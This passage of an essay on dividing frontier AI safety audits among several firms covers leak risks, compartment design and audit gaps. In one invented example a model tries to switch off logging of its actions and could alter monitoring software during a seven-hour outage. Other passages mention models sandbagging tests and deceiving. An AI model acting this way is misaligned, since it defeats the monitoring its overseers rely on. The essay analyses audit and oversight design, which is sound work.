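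Splitting the audit lowers the expected loss from hackers only if the compartments are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. This differs from the result for careless staff because splitting increases the number of firms but not the number of people.

Suppose combining all four compartments is worth another four units to a thief. The expected loss with a single firm is then 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 units. With four firms it stays at about 0.08, since hackers are very unlikely to break into all four independently. The split would be better as long as each firm's risk stayed below 4%.

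Small specialist firms could plausibly exceed that limit. METR hired a security lead, among other improvements, after its incidents, and every firm in a split audit would need comparable protection. The four risks may not be independent either. The attackers who probed METR used AI agents heavily to find weaknesses, and they could run the same agents against four firms in a week. A failure at a shared cloud provider or login service could also expose several firms at once.

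A lead auditor can cancel the benefit of splitting. If the lead keeps its own copy of all the evidence, four firms hold one compartment each and a fifth holds everything. At a 2% risk for each firm, the expected loss is about 0.08 units from the four firms plus 0.16 from the lead. The total of 0.24 is worse than the 0.16 from giving everything to one auditor. A lead auditor that receives only short findings adds much less to the expected loss.

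### Secrets that are worth more together

The complete recipe for training a model is probably worth more to a thief than part of it. The recipe includes the code, the data and the hyperparameters, which are the settings that control training. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that even fine-tuning, a short round of additional training, usually needs settings that engineers have chosen over weeks or months of testing. A thief with only the data would have to repeat that work.

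Security information is similar. A plan of the company's defences and a record of the hours when a monitor was off are each useful to an intruder, and together they show where and when to go in. This is a good reason to give security documents and monitoring records to different auditors, although an auditor would also need both to notice the weakness.

Other secrets are damaging even if nothing else leaks. A thief who has a model's weights gains little more from the board minutes, and a single training method may be short enough to explain in a conversation. Placing such a secret in one compartment reduces the number of people who see it. But if an audit firm stores the secret, the 2% risk of a hack is the same whether the firm holds one compartment or four. The better protection is to keep the secret off the auditor's computers or, at the extreme, to withhold it from the auditor.

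Anthropic withholds its model architectures, the internal designs of its models, even from METR because it considers them at high risk of leaking, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Withholding them has a drawback, because a new architecture can affect safety. For example, some designs might let a model reason for longer without writing down its steps, which developers and auditors rely on to notice misbehaviour.

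It is not always obvious which pieces belong together. Casper and colleagues note that a developer can probably share a small subset of the weights without much risk, but that an auditor may be able to reconstruct the weights from the results of certain calculations made with them. Two auditors who each receive a harmless set of such results might together hold enough to do this. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which a developer can object to particular requests and someone rules on the objection.

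### Cutting leaks without splitting

A developer can reduce leaks in several ways that still let an auditor see the whole company. The simplest is to have the auditors work on its premises and devices. OpenAI will do this with Transluce, as it did with METR and Redwood in the summer. If the evidence never leaves the building, a hacker who breaks into the audit firm finds only notes and drafts. This removes most of the danger that would justify hiring several firms.

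However, on-site auditors depend on what the company loads onto those devices. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reported that they needed six days, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes that auditors examine the most sensitive files in secure reading rooms like those that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use. The rooms are soundproof and shielded against electronic signals, and visitors usually hand over their phones. Auditors could study a model's weights there without being able to carry them away.

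Auditors can also run tests without holding the secret. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let an auditor run any analysis on a model's inner workings but not copy the weights. In another version, the auditor develops a test on a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real ones. Casper and colleagues warn that nobody has yet worked out how to make such interfaces comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

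A secure enclave provides similar protection in hardware. It is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot normally read, so an auditor's test could run inside it and only the result would come out. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) studies a related technique for protecting users' data. Methods like these are more useful for questions the auditor can write down in advance than for browsing.

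*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the AI Assurance Levels, suggests showing some material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize anything too sensitive to show at all. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which is hard if the developer controls the system.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers time limits and rate limits, which restrict how much any one person can collect. It also observes that a company exposes less if its own internal auditors, who report to the board, do the sensitive work. However, outsiders have more reason to doubt those auditors' independence.

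To keep knowledge from reaching a rival, a developer can require cooling-off periods, during which a person may not move between an auditor and an AI company. Brundage and colleagues want these to apply in both directions, and OpenAI includes them in its rules for embedded assessors. A ban on serving two developers at once would go further. It would have forced METR to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and ruled out its comparison of four companies that spring.

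The table gives a rough assessment of each measure against the three kinds of leak that start with an auditor's staff or computers.

| Measure | Careless or bribed person | Hacked audit firm | Knowledge carried to a rival | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work on company devices | Fewer copies to lose | Little to steal | No effect | The company controls what the auditor receives |
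| Secure reading room | Very hard to copy anything | Little to steal | No effect | Slow, and awkward for an auditor with its own tools |
| Remote tests or secure enclave | Auditor never holds the secret | Only results to steal | Less to carry | Poor for open-ended investigation |
| Non-disclosure terms | Some deterrence | No effect | Some deterrence | May make auditors too cautious in public |
| Cooling-off periods and bans on serving rivals | No effect | No effect | Delays it | Fewer available auditors and fewer comparisons |
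| Split audit | Smaller leaks | Smaller thefts, more targets | Each person carries less | No auditor sees the whole |

Splitting the audit limits what each auditor learns. This gives it an advantage here over the other measures, which can't make an auditor forget what it has learned. Clean teams in company mergers and need-to-know rules in defence rely on the same principle.

### Whether employees leak more than auditors

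Developers already trust many of their own staff with these secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that the legal safeguards used in financial auditing could reduce the risk from AI auditors to about the level of the risk from employees. They add that employees may be more likely to leak tacit knowledge, the know-how people carry in their heads, because developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. They base this on reasoning, not measured leak rates. They are also unsure whether a company without outside legal backing could enforce its rules on visiting auditors as effectively as on employees.

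The argument matters for splitting because an audit adds to a risk of leaks that already exists. We can apply the assumed 0.5% chance to employees as well.

| Employees who already know the secret | Chance of a leak without an audit | With six auditors added | With 24 auditors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 77.8% | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 15.7% |

Splitting the audit lowers the total risk of a leak by eight percentage points for a secret that only ten employees know, but by less than two points for one that 300 know. A split therefore reduces the risk most for closely held material, such as an unpatched security flaw or a decision before the board, and only slightly for a method that half the research department uses every day.

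OpenAI has suspected its own employees of leaking more than once. Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, though Silicon did not know what the information was. The 2026 dismissals are harder to classify because they involved both employees and an outside investigator.

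### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the story "confused". Within weeks the company opened an investigation into the leak. The Wall Street Journal reported that security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher on the app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

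Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. He denied giving The Information any confidential material. METR has since hired him.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The company said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers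 in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no more specific explanation.

The researchers denied sharing confidential information outside the company and said they had never received a written explanation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduced a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said he had removed company secrets from a safety proposal before showing it to Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately. OpenAI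 told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, so the case is weak evidence that either employees or auditors leak. It does show that a suspected leak can hinder an audit. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wanted clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Apollo's list of approved employees is one such rule. It protects the people on the list but makes it riskier for everyone else to speak.

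The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back entirely, since METR was one of the four auditors it announced in November.

### Evidence on leaks by auditors

Accountants have leaked clients' information, and hackers have broken into accounting firms. A senior KPMG partner in Los Angeles pleaded guilty in 2013 to giving a friend confidential information about the companies he audited, which the friend used to trade shares. In 2017 Deloitte confirmed that hackers had got into its email system, though it said the breach had affected very few clients. Cases like these don't show how often either kind of leak happens, because some leaks are never detected.

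Financial auditors also face penalties that AI auditors mostly do not. Casper and colleagues describe the American system, in which a public board sets common standards for registered auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission can act against those who exploit a client's information. An AI auditor is constrained mainly by its contract and by the fear that developers will not invite it back.

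For AI, the closest evidence is METR's account of its two incidents. The account is unusually frank, though METR wrote it and made minor wording changes after showing it to several of the AI companies it works with. Holding only a quarter of a developer's secrets would not have made either incident less likely. But if the attackers had succeeded in May, the damage would have depended on how much METR was storing.

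### When splitting is worth its cost

A developer that worries about hackers breaching an audit firm should first try to keep its evidence on its own premises and devices. If that works, splitting the audit among several firms adds little protection against hackers. The case for splitting is stronger when auditors must take material away, or when they could do serious harm with what they remember.

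Splitting an audit to limit leaks makes sense only if the secrets are worth much more together than apart and few employees already know them. Each audit firm also has to protect its part nearly as well as a single auditor would protect the whole, and no lead auditor should keep a complete copy. Weights and architectures don't meet the first condition, so a developer is better off controlling access to them directly.

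The reduction in harm from leaks must also exceed the harm from problems that the auditors miss because none of them sees enough. In the example with hackers, splitting reduced the harm from leaks by 0.08 units when the secrets were worth more together. If an undetected cross-boundary risk would do 20 units of harm, splitting loses its advantage once it raises the chance of missing one by 0.4 percentage points. The developer should not make this calculation alone, because it gets most of the benefit from fewer leaks, while the public may suffer much of the harm from a missed danger.

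## Choosing the boundaries and assigning the auditors

A developer that splits its audit has to decide what goes into each compartment and who gets it. The literature on AI auditing offers no standard procedure for this, but it supplies most of the parts of one:

1. List the claims to test.
2. List the evidence that each claim needs.
3. Find the smallest access that would settle each claim.
4. Group the claims that share evidence.
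5. Place the boundaries where the fewest claims cross them.
6. Add overlap for the gravest claims.
7. Match auditors to compartments by skill, security clearance and conflicts of interest.
8. Agree in advance how an auditor can get its compartment widened.

### Listing the claims and their evidence

The developer should not write the list of claims alone, because it could leave out an awkward claim, and no auditor would then have the evidence to test that claim. Gomez and colleagues, who write about auditors inside AI companies, start instead from a possible harm, trace the steps that lead to it, and mark each point where a control should stop it. For a catastrophic cyberattack by someone misusing a model, they list five controls: tests for dangerous abilities, filters on the model's output, monitoring after release, incident response, and the decision to release. Each control gives an auditor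 a claim to test, for example that monitoring detects this kind of misuse.

Suppose the fictional developer from the leak calculations, whose audit needs 24 people, makes eight claims, and the evidence consists of six kinds of information. The example leaves out staff interviews, which don't fit neatly into any one compartment.

| Claim | What the developer says | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
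| Biology | Released models give a novice no real help with a biological weapon | Models |
| Cyberattack | Safeguards stop customers from using released models for serious attacks | Models |
| Deception | Training did not reward models for deceiving people | Models, training records |
| Hidden ability | Models do not underperform on purpose in tests | Models, training records |
| Large runs | The company disclosed every large training run | Compute accounts |
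| Monitoring | The company monitored all internal use of its strongest model | Compute accounts, monitoring records |
| Theft | Nobody could copy the weights without setting off an alarm | Security documents, monitoring records |
| Release | Managers followed the safety framework before each release | Decision logs |

The last column already reflects the third step. An auditor can check the large runs claim without training records by comparing the compute accounts with the developer's own list of disclosed runs. Another can check the release claim without access to the models by using the decision logs to see whether managers had the required test results when they approved a release. The auditors who test the models assess whether those results were accurate.

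METR has worked with reduced access of this kind. OpenAI tested whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published, until the model became dangerous. METR reviewed the test method from documents alone, as Gomez and colleagues describe. For Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models, METR relied mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions.

An auditor's access can be reduced only so far before it changes what the auditor can conclude. Gomez and colleagues sort information into four classes, roughly from least to most sensitive. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, shows what the company intends. Procedural information, such as system documentation, shows how the company designed a control. Operational information, such as incident records and interviews, shows whether staff use the control as designed. Technical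 information, such as logs, test results and weights, shows how the models and systems behave. Without operational information, an auditor can conclude that a control is well designed but not that it works. An auditor who lacks technical information cannot vouch for a model's behaviour.

Auditors face a trade-off between scope and access. An auditor that reads every policy in the company has a broad scope and learns little worth stealing, but it can draw only weak conclusions. An auditor that examines one training run in depth can draw stronger conclusions, but only about that run. Gomez and colleagues want an auditor that lacks technical access to offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

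### Five ways to cut

The most familiar way to divide the work is by type of risk, with one auditor for biological weapons, one for cyberattacks and one for misbehaving models. This suits the available auditors because they already specialize this way. SecureBio knows biology, penetration testers (security specialists who try to break into a client's systems) know cyberattacks, and Apollo Research knows deception. But all three auditors need the same models, so if each had eight people, all 24 would see them. The claims about monitoring, theft, large runs and release matter for every type of risk, so each auditor would examine them only as they relate to its own risk, or no auditor would examine them at all. The results also depend on each other, because a reassuring result on biology means little if the model hides its abilities in tests.

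Splitting the audit by part of the company (training, security, deployment and governance) is easier to enforce, since each department usually keeps its own records and controls who may read them. Ordinary firms could do much of the work. Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors of access controls, logging and incident response can borrow from mature IT practice, and that governance audits rely mostly on interviews and documents.

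The weakness of this cut is that one department's controls often exist to contain another's risks. An auditor of the monitoring system can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) but not how often jailbreaks succeed. An auditor of governance may find sensible committees in charge of controls that don't work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit agency that hackers breached in 2017, which had risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known flaws. At the fictional developer, this cut divides the deception, hidden ability, monitoring and theft claims among several auditors.

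A developer could also divide the audit by stage of a model's life, from data collection and training to testing, release and use. Privacy specialists could examine the data, evaluation labs the testing, and IT auditors the systems in use. Each auditor would have natural start and end points. This division would also fit the advice of Brundage and colleagues that events such as training runs and releases should trigger reviews, while slower-moving matters such as governance need review only once or twice a year.

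However, some of the most useful checks compare two stages. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracing a worrying output back to the training data that caused it, and confirming that the company released the same version it tested. An auditor confined to one stage can't do either check. It also can't verify the claims about deception and hidden abilities, which require comparing stages too, or the claim about theft, because a thief can take the weights during training, testing or use.

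Dividing the audit by the claims in a safety case gives each auditor whatever it needs to check its claim. Apollo's work at OpenAI similarly starts from four claims about subversion. No claim is split between auditors, and a specialist can take any claim it has the skills for. But a safety case is an argument, and the auditors may confirm every claim without anyone checking that the claims together support the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop a standard framework for combining evidence about a whole company in this way. Several auditors will also need the same information.

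The last option is to divide the audit by how sensitive the material is. Gomez and colleagues outline a version with two tiers. Generalist auditors read policies, governance documents, and personnel and finance records on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators examine weights, red-teaming logs and security incidents in a closed environment from which they cannot export data. Few people then need a high clearance. An accounting firm could do the generalist work, and a public body or a specialist lab could do the technical work.

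Dividing the audit by sensitivity tends to separate a company's policies from the records of what it did, because policies are usually less sensitive than logs. Gomez and colleagues note that in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, documented procedures existed, but auditors who looked at daily operations found that staff had not followed them. In their illustrative audit plan, a review of incident response alone uses all four classes of information. At the fictional developer, nearly everything except the decision logs is highly sensitive, so the upper-tier auditor would see almost the whole company, which defeats the purpose of splitting the audit.

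### Counting the broken claims

None of these five ways of dividing the audit starts from which claims share evidence. At the fictional developer, models and training records belong together because auditors need both to check the claims about deception and hidden abilities. Monitoring records belong with compute accounts for one claim and with security documents for another. Decision logs can have their own compartment. Dividing the evidence into three compartments on this basis keeps the evidence for each claim together, but eight people see each secret.

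With four compartments, only six people see each secret, but at least one claim has to break. Of the 65 ways to sort six kinds of information into four compartments, only two break just one claim. One breaks the monitoring claim by separating compute accounts from monitoring records, and the other breaks the theft claim by separating security documents from monitoring records. The table uses the second, since an intruder who had both the security documents and the monitoring records would know where and when to attack.

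It compares this way of dividing the audit with dividing it by part of the company, and with assigning each claim to a separate auditor with a team of three. The figures are the number of people who see each kind of information.

| | By part of the company | By shared evidence | One auditor per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Deployment auditor: 6 | Model auditor: 6 | Four auditors: 12 |
| Training records | Training auditor: 6 | Model auditor: 6 | Two auditors: 6 |
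| Compute accounts | Training auditor: 6 | Operations auditor: 6 | Two auditors: 6 |
| Monitoring records | Deployment auditor: 6 | Operations auditor: 6 | Two auditors: 6 |
| Security documents | Security auditor: 6 | Security auditor: 6 | One auditor: 3 |
| Decision logs | Governance auditor: 6 | Governance auditor: 6 | One auditor: 3 |
| Claims that need more than one compartment | 4: deception, hidden ability, monitoring, theft | 1: theft | 0 |

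Moving the boundaries reduces the number of broken claims from four to one without showing any secret to more people. However, when the developer divides the audit by shared evidence, six people see both the models and the training records, whereas nobody sees both when it divides the audit by part of the company. The models and records are worth more to a rival together than apart. A developer that considers this combination its most valuable secret may reasonably prefer to break the two claims and find another way to test them.

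Giving each claim to a separate auditor works better than one might expect. No claim is split between auditors, and the average secret still reaches only six people. However, four firms and 12 people now see the models, and the developer has to find eight firms that can protect what they receive.

The result also depends on limiting access. If the claim about large runs had needed training records and the claim about release had needed the models, the cut by shared evidence would have broken three claims, and the cut by part of the company would have broken five.

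A real audit would have many more claims and kinds of information. Twelve kinds can go into four compartments in 611,501 ways, which are too many to check by hand, but a short program can check them easily. The designers should give the most serious claims more weight, so that the program does not choose a split that protects two minor claims but breaks a major one. The program can account only for problems that somebody thought to turn into a claim, so the auditors need other methods to find the rest.

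### Adding overlap for the gravest claims

Only the claim about theft of the weights still breaks at the fictional developer, and it is among the most serious claims. To repair it, the developer could also give the security auditor all the monitoring records. Twelve people would then see those records, and six of them would also have the plans of the developer's defences.

A narrower overlap would be enough. The security auditor needs to know whether an alarm goes off when someone tries to copy the weights, so it needs alarm records only from the servers that store the weights. The developer can reduce the danger further by sharing records from the previous quarter, after it has fixed any gaps they reveal. This delay is acceptable for checking how well the alarms worked but not for catching a theft in progress, which remains the developer's job.

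### Matching auditors to compartments

Brundage and colleagues name several kinds of organisation that could take part, including AI assessment nonprofits, law firms, accounting firms, penetration testers and government bodies. If the fictional developer's audit is split by shared evidence, an AI evaluation lab could take the models and training records, an IT audit firm the compute and monitoring records, a penetration-testing firm the security documents, and a law or accounting firm the decision logs. The biology claim needs rarer skills, so the evaluation lab might have to bring in a specialist, who would also see the models.

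Security clearance matters most where the evidence concerns weapons or could help a foreign state. Stein and colleagues say that public bodies have the best access, because they can hold clearances and legal powers, but that their resources are inflexible. Private auditors chosen by the company can expand more easily, but may be lenient so that the company chooses them again.

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares directly in the developer and that everyone else involved disclose any they hold. They would let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead an audit. In a split audit without a lead auditor, each firm signs for its own part, so it makes sense to apply the stricter rules for lead auditors to every firm.

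Splitting the audit can reduce one conflict of interest, an auditor's financial dependence on the developer. In other fields, a client that pays more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees is typically considered a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that earns $10 million a year in fees would get 40% of them from a $4 million audit. If it took only a quarter of the audit and filled the rest of its time with other clients, that share would fall to 10%.

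Other conflicts depend on the compartment. An auditor shouldn't examine systems it helped to build or repair, which is the problem with Goodfire's work at OpenAI. A firm that also works for a rival developer is a poor choice to audit training records, because its staff could carry useful methods to the rival. It would be safer to give that firm security documents, since a competitor gains little from knowing how another company guards its servers.

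### Agreeing how to widen a compartment

Auditors sometimes discover only during the work that they need something outside their compartment. Suppose the fictional developer's operations auditor finds that an unlabelled job used thousands of chips for nine days. To learn what the job was, the auditor needs the training records for those days, but only the model auditor may see them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that the contract state the conditions for expanding, restricting or revoking access, and provide for quick escalation and independent mediation of disputes. For instance, the operations auditor's contract could entitle the auditor to the matching training records within two working days for any unexplained job above a certain size. If the company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an "adverse inference", that is, treat the refusal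 as evidence against the company. Financial auditors follow similar rules when a client withholds records.

An auditor that requests a record outside its part of the audit also reveals to the developer what it suspects. The contract could therefore let an auditor open a fixed number of these records each month without giving reasons, so that it could mix the record it wants with others picked at random. This would protect an investigation better than Transluce's arrangement at OpenAI, under which Transluce has to ask and OpenAI decides.

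### Clean teams in company mergers

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. Until the deal closes, they remain separate businesses and are often competitors. The buyer needs to study the target's prices and customers without letting its own sales staff learn them, because the staff could use that information if the deal fell through. In 2013, according to JD Supra, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Bosley, the largest provider of hair replacement procedures, had illegally exchanged sensitive information about its business.

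The usual solution is a clean team, a group that may see the confidential information because its members have no role in which they could misuse it. FTC staff recommend clean teams and outside consultants when companies must exchange such information before a merger. The law firm Weil (2018) advises that antitrust lawyers vet the members before the companies exchange any information. Another firm, Masuda Funai, excludes from the team anyone responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy. Members may not save the files on shared company drives, and the companies set rules for destroying documents when the review ends.

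The team's reports to the rest of the business should include sensitive information only in "blinded, aggregated" form, meaning as combined figures without identifying details. A report could give the average difference between the two companies' prices, for example, but not the price any one customer pays. Jones Day (2018) adds that antitrust lawyers can help review each report and redact it where necessary before it goes out.

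According to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, EU guidelines now say that competitors can use clean teams or independent trustees to control an exchange of information in any context, not only in mergers. Rival AI developers could in principle use either to compare safety findings.

A clean team is the nearest commercial model for a split audit. The team can see and combine sensitive information from both companies, but a barrier separates it from everyone else. In a split audit, the barriers are between the auditors themselves. The rules on who can join a clean team also suit a split audit, whose designers can exclude people whose other work would let them exploit what they learn.

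The rules on reports are harder to copy. An average is often enough to value a company, but a safety problem may lie in a single detail. A report that monitoring worked for 99% of a month leaves out which seven hours it missed, and someone may have run a large unexplained job during them. In a merger, the companies' own lawyers review the reports, but if an AI developer's lawyers had the same power over an audit, they could remove the findings that embarrassed the developer.

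### Producing facts and analysing evidence

A developer can also divide an audit by task. In notes on third-party risk assessment posted on LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". Fact generation means establishing new facts, for instance by testing a model for dangerous abilities or trying to break into a company's network. Evidence analysis means judging what the available facts imply about risk, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report.

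Shlegeris doubts that the same organisation should both judge the overall risk and run tests such as penetration tests, because the skills seem very different to him. He also expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter during the most dangerous period, with the company reporting the rest. Someone judging the overall risk would then be several steps removed from any single test, and would gain little from having the penetration testers as colleagues. He finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, treat the two tasks as one.

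The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes between confirming a developer's tests and running independent ones. OpenAI has had outsiders review its methods and evidence, and hopes to extend this to cases where outsiders cannot practically run the tests themselves. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and found that different bodies sometimes handle different stages. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, the operators' internal auditors help collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

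Separating the tasks can also protect secrets. At the fictional developer, penetration testers with the security documents might try ten times to copy the weights. They could then report that they succeeded three times and set off the alarm in only one of those three. An analyst could use that result to judge the theft claim without seeing a plan of the defences.

But the analyst would need to know how hard the testers tried. Three successes in ten attempts suggest weaker security if the testers started from outside than if they started with an employee's password. Testers may resist explaining their methods, because a developer that learns the test questions can prepare its models for them. In Shlegeris's classification of existing projects, auditors keep secrets in this way only in projects that generate facts, which include tests for dangerous abilities.

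Another reason to keep the tasks together is that a good investigator chooses each test in light of the last result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and adjust the scope as they go. They also want the lead auditor to see the results of any separate security assessment, so that the auditors don't overlook anything between ordinary security risks and those specific to AI, such as someone corrupting a model's training data. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of spring 2026, which is on Shlegeris's list, combined both tasks. Even the work of producing facts is hard to subdivide. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, note that developing a test and conducting it are sometimes hard to separate.

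Assigning evidence gathering and interpretation to different auditors works better for the claim about theft than for the claim about deception. Penetration testers can agree in advance what counts as a successful break-in and report the result in a few lines. An auditor looking for deception may not know what to test until it has read the training records and watched the model respond, so whoever interprets the evidence should also be able to gather more.

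## Finding the risks that fall between auditors

Well-placed boundaries keep together the evidence for every claim on the designers' list. But a problem that nobody listed can still lie across them.

An auditor that judges the whole company by the part it examined makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They name four kinds. Splitting an audit makes all four more likely, because the information that would correct one auditor's mistake may be available only to another. The examples in the table are invented.

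| Abstraction error | What one auditor correctly finds | What only another auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness: judging the company by its best-behaved system | The flagship model has good safeguards | Compute accounts show heavy internal use of a second model with fewer safeguards |
| Configuration drift: relying on a test of an outdated set-up | The model and its filters passed in March | Decision logs show that managers relaxed a filter in May |
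| Non-compositional safety: assuming that safe components make a safe system | The model refuses harmful requests in a chat | Internal records show the same model running long chains of small tasks that nobody reviews together |
| Boundary mismatch: checking the strong defence and missing the weak one | Outsiders cannot get past the public product's login and limits | Security documents show that hundreds of employees can copy the weights |

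Brundage and colleagues add that people tend to audit what is easiest to read, often without meaning to. An auditor whose compartment is one department's tidy records is especially likely to do this.

### Three passes and one danger

The fictional developer from the earlier examples has a model auditor, an operations auditor, a security auditor and a governance auditor. Suppose the model auditor gives the strongest model 1,000 coding tasks, and in two of them the model tries to switch off the logging of its actions. The model auditor accepts this rate because the company monitors the model in real use and would catch such attempts.

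The security auditor sees from the list of permissions that the model may edit the company's internal code, including the monitoring software. It accepts this because staff can reverse any edit that the monitoring system flags. The operations auditor finds that monitoring worked for 99% of the month and failed for seven hours during an upgrade. It accepts this because the gap was short and there was no sign of an intruder.

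Now suppose the model carried out 3,000 tasks during those seven hours. If it behaved as in the tests, it made about six attempts to switch off logging, and the chance that it made at least one is 1 − 0.998^3000, or 99.8%. A successful attempt could have altered the monitoring software so that it did not report later ones. Each auditor judged its own part reasonably but relied on another part being in order, and nobody knew all three facts.

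### How many problems cross a boundary

Suppose that recognising a problem takes *m* facts, and that each fact falls at random into one of *k* equal compartments. The chance that all the facts land in the same compartment is *k* × (1/*k*)^*m*, or 1/*k*^(*m*−1). Otherwise the problem crosses a boundary, which quickly becomes more likely as *m* and *k* grow.

| Compartments | Two-fact problems that cross a boundary | Three-fact problems that cross a boundary |
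|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% |
| 8 | 88% | 98% |

Related records tend to be stored together, and good designers keep them together when they divide an audit, so real facts are not spread among auditors at random. The fictional developer had four claims that each needed two kinds of information. Splitting the audit by shared evidence sent the two kinds to different auditors for only one of these claims, compared with the three expected by chance, while splitting it by part of the company did so for all four.

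The share is probably larger for problems that the designers did not foresee, and nobody knows what it is for a real AI developer.

### When specialists find more

Splitting an audit may also help to find problems, because a specialist team usually examines its own area in more depth than a general team does. Suppose that one team with full access finds 50% of the problems within a single area and 40% of those that cross areas. Suppose also that specialists in a split audit find 70% of the first kind but only 10% of the second.

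If *c* is the share of problems that cross a boundary, the single team finds 0.5(1 − *c*) + 0.4*c* of all problems, and the split audit finds 0.7(1 − *c*) + 0.1*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 40%, and the split audit finds more only when *c* is lower.

| Share of problems that cross a boundary | Found by one team, per 100 | Found by a split audit, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 64 |
| 40% | 46 | 46 |
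| 75% | 42.5 | 25 |

Splitting the audit breaks even when the share of problems that cross areas equals the specialists' gain inside areas divided by the sum of that gain and their loss across areas, here 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 40%. Suppose half of all problems show up in a single fact and half need two. With four areas and random boundaries, 37.5% of problems would cross, and splitting would be slightly better. Boundaries that separated the facts in only a quarter of the two-fact problems would reduce the share to 12.5%, and splitting would be much better.

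However, this calculation counts every problem equally. If a cross-boundary problem does three times as much harm as an ordinary one, splitting prevents more harm only when fewer than 18% of problems cross a boundary. The detection rates are also guesses, and a single auditor could narrow the gap by hiring specialists.

The 10% is not fixed, however. If the auditors could find 25% of cross-boundary problems while remaining compartmentalized, the break-even point would rise from 40% to 57%. Three well-documented failures outside AI show why these problems are hard to find, although dividing the work was only one of several causes in each.

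### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. DW reported that investigators suspected software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which appeared to have pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a modified version of an older 737. After the crashes, it asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to review how it had certified the flight controls. The rules for modified aircraft required Boeing to assess the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that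 it worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their combined effects.

Nobody carried out an integrated safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing described it to the FAA in fragments across several documents, many of which were revisions of documents about the older model.

Boeing also changed MCAS while developing the aircraft. It originally worked only at high speeds, as on a military tanker that already used it. During flight tests Boeing extended it to low speeds, but did not update the safety assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. A separate analysis of the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air examined only the worst combination of failures. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to revisit the analysis after introducing MCAS. As a result, nobody properly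 examined what MCAS would do if just one sensor failed.

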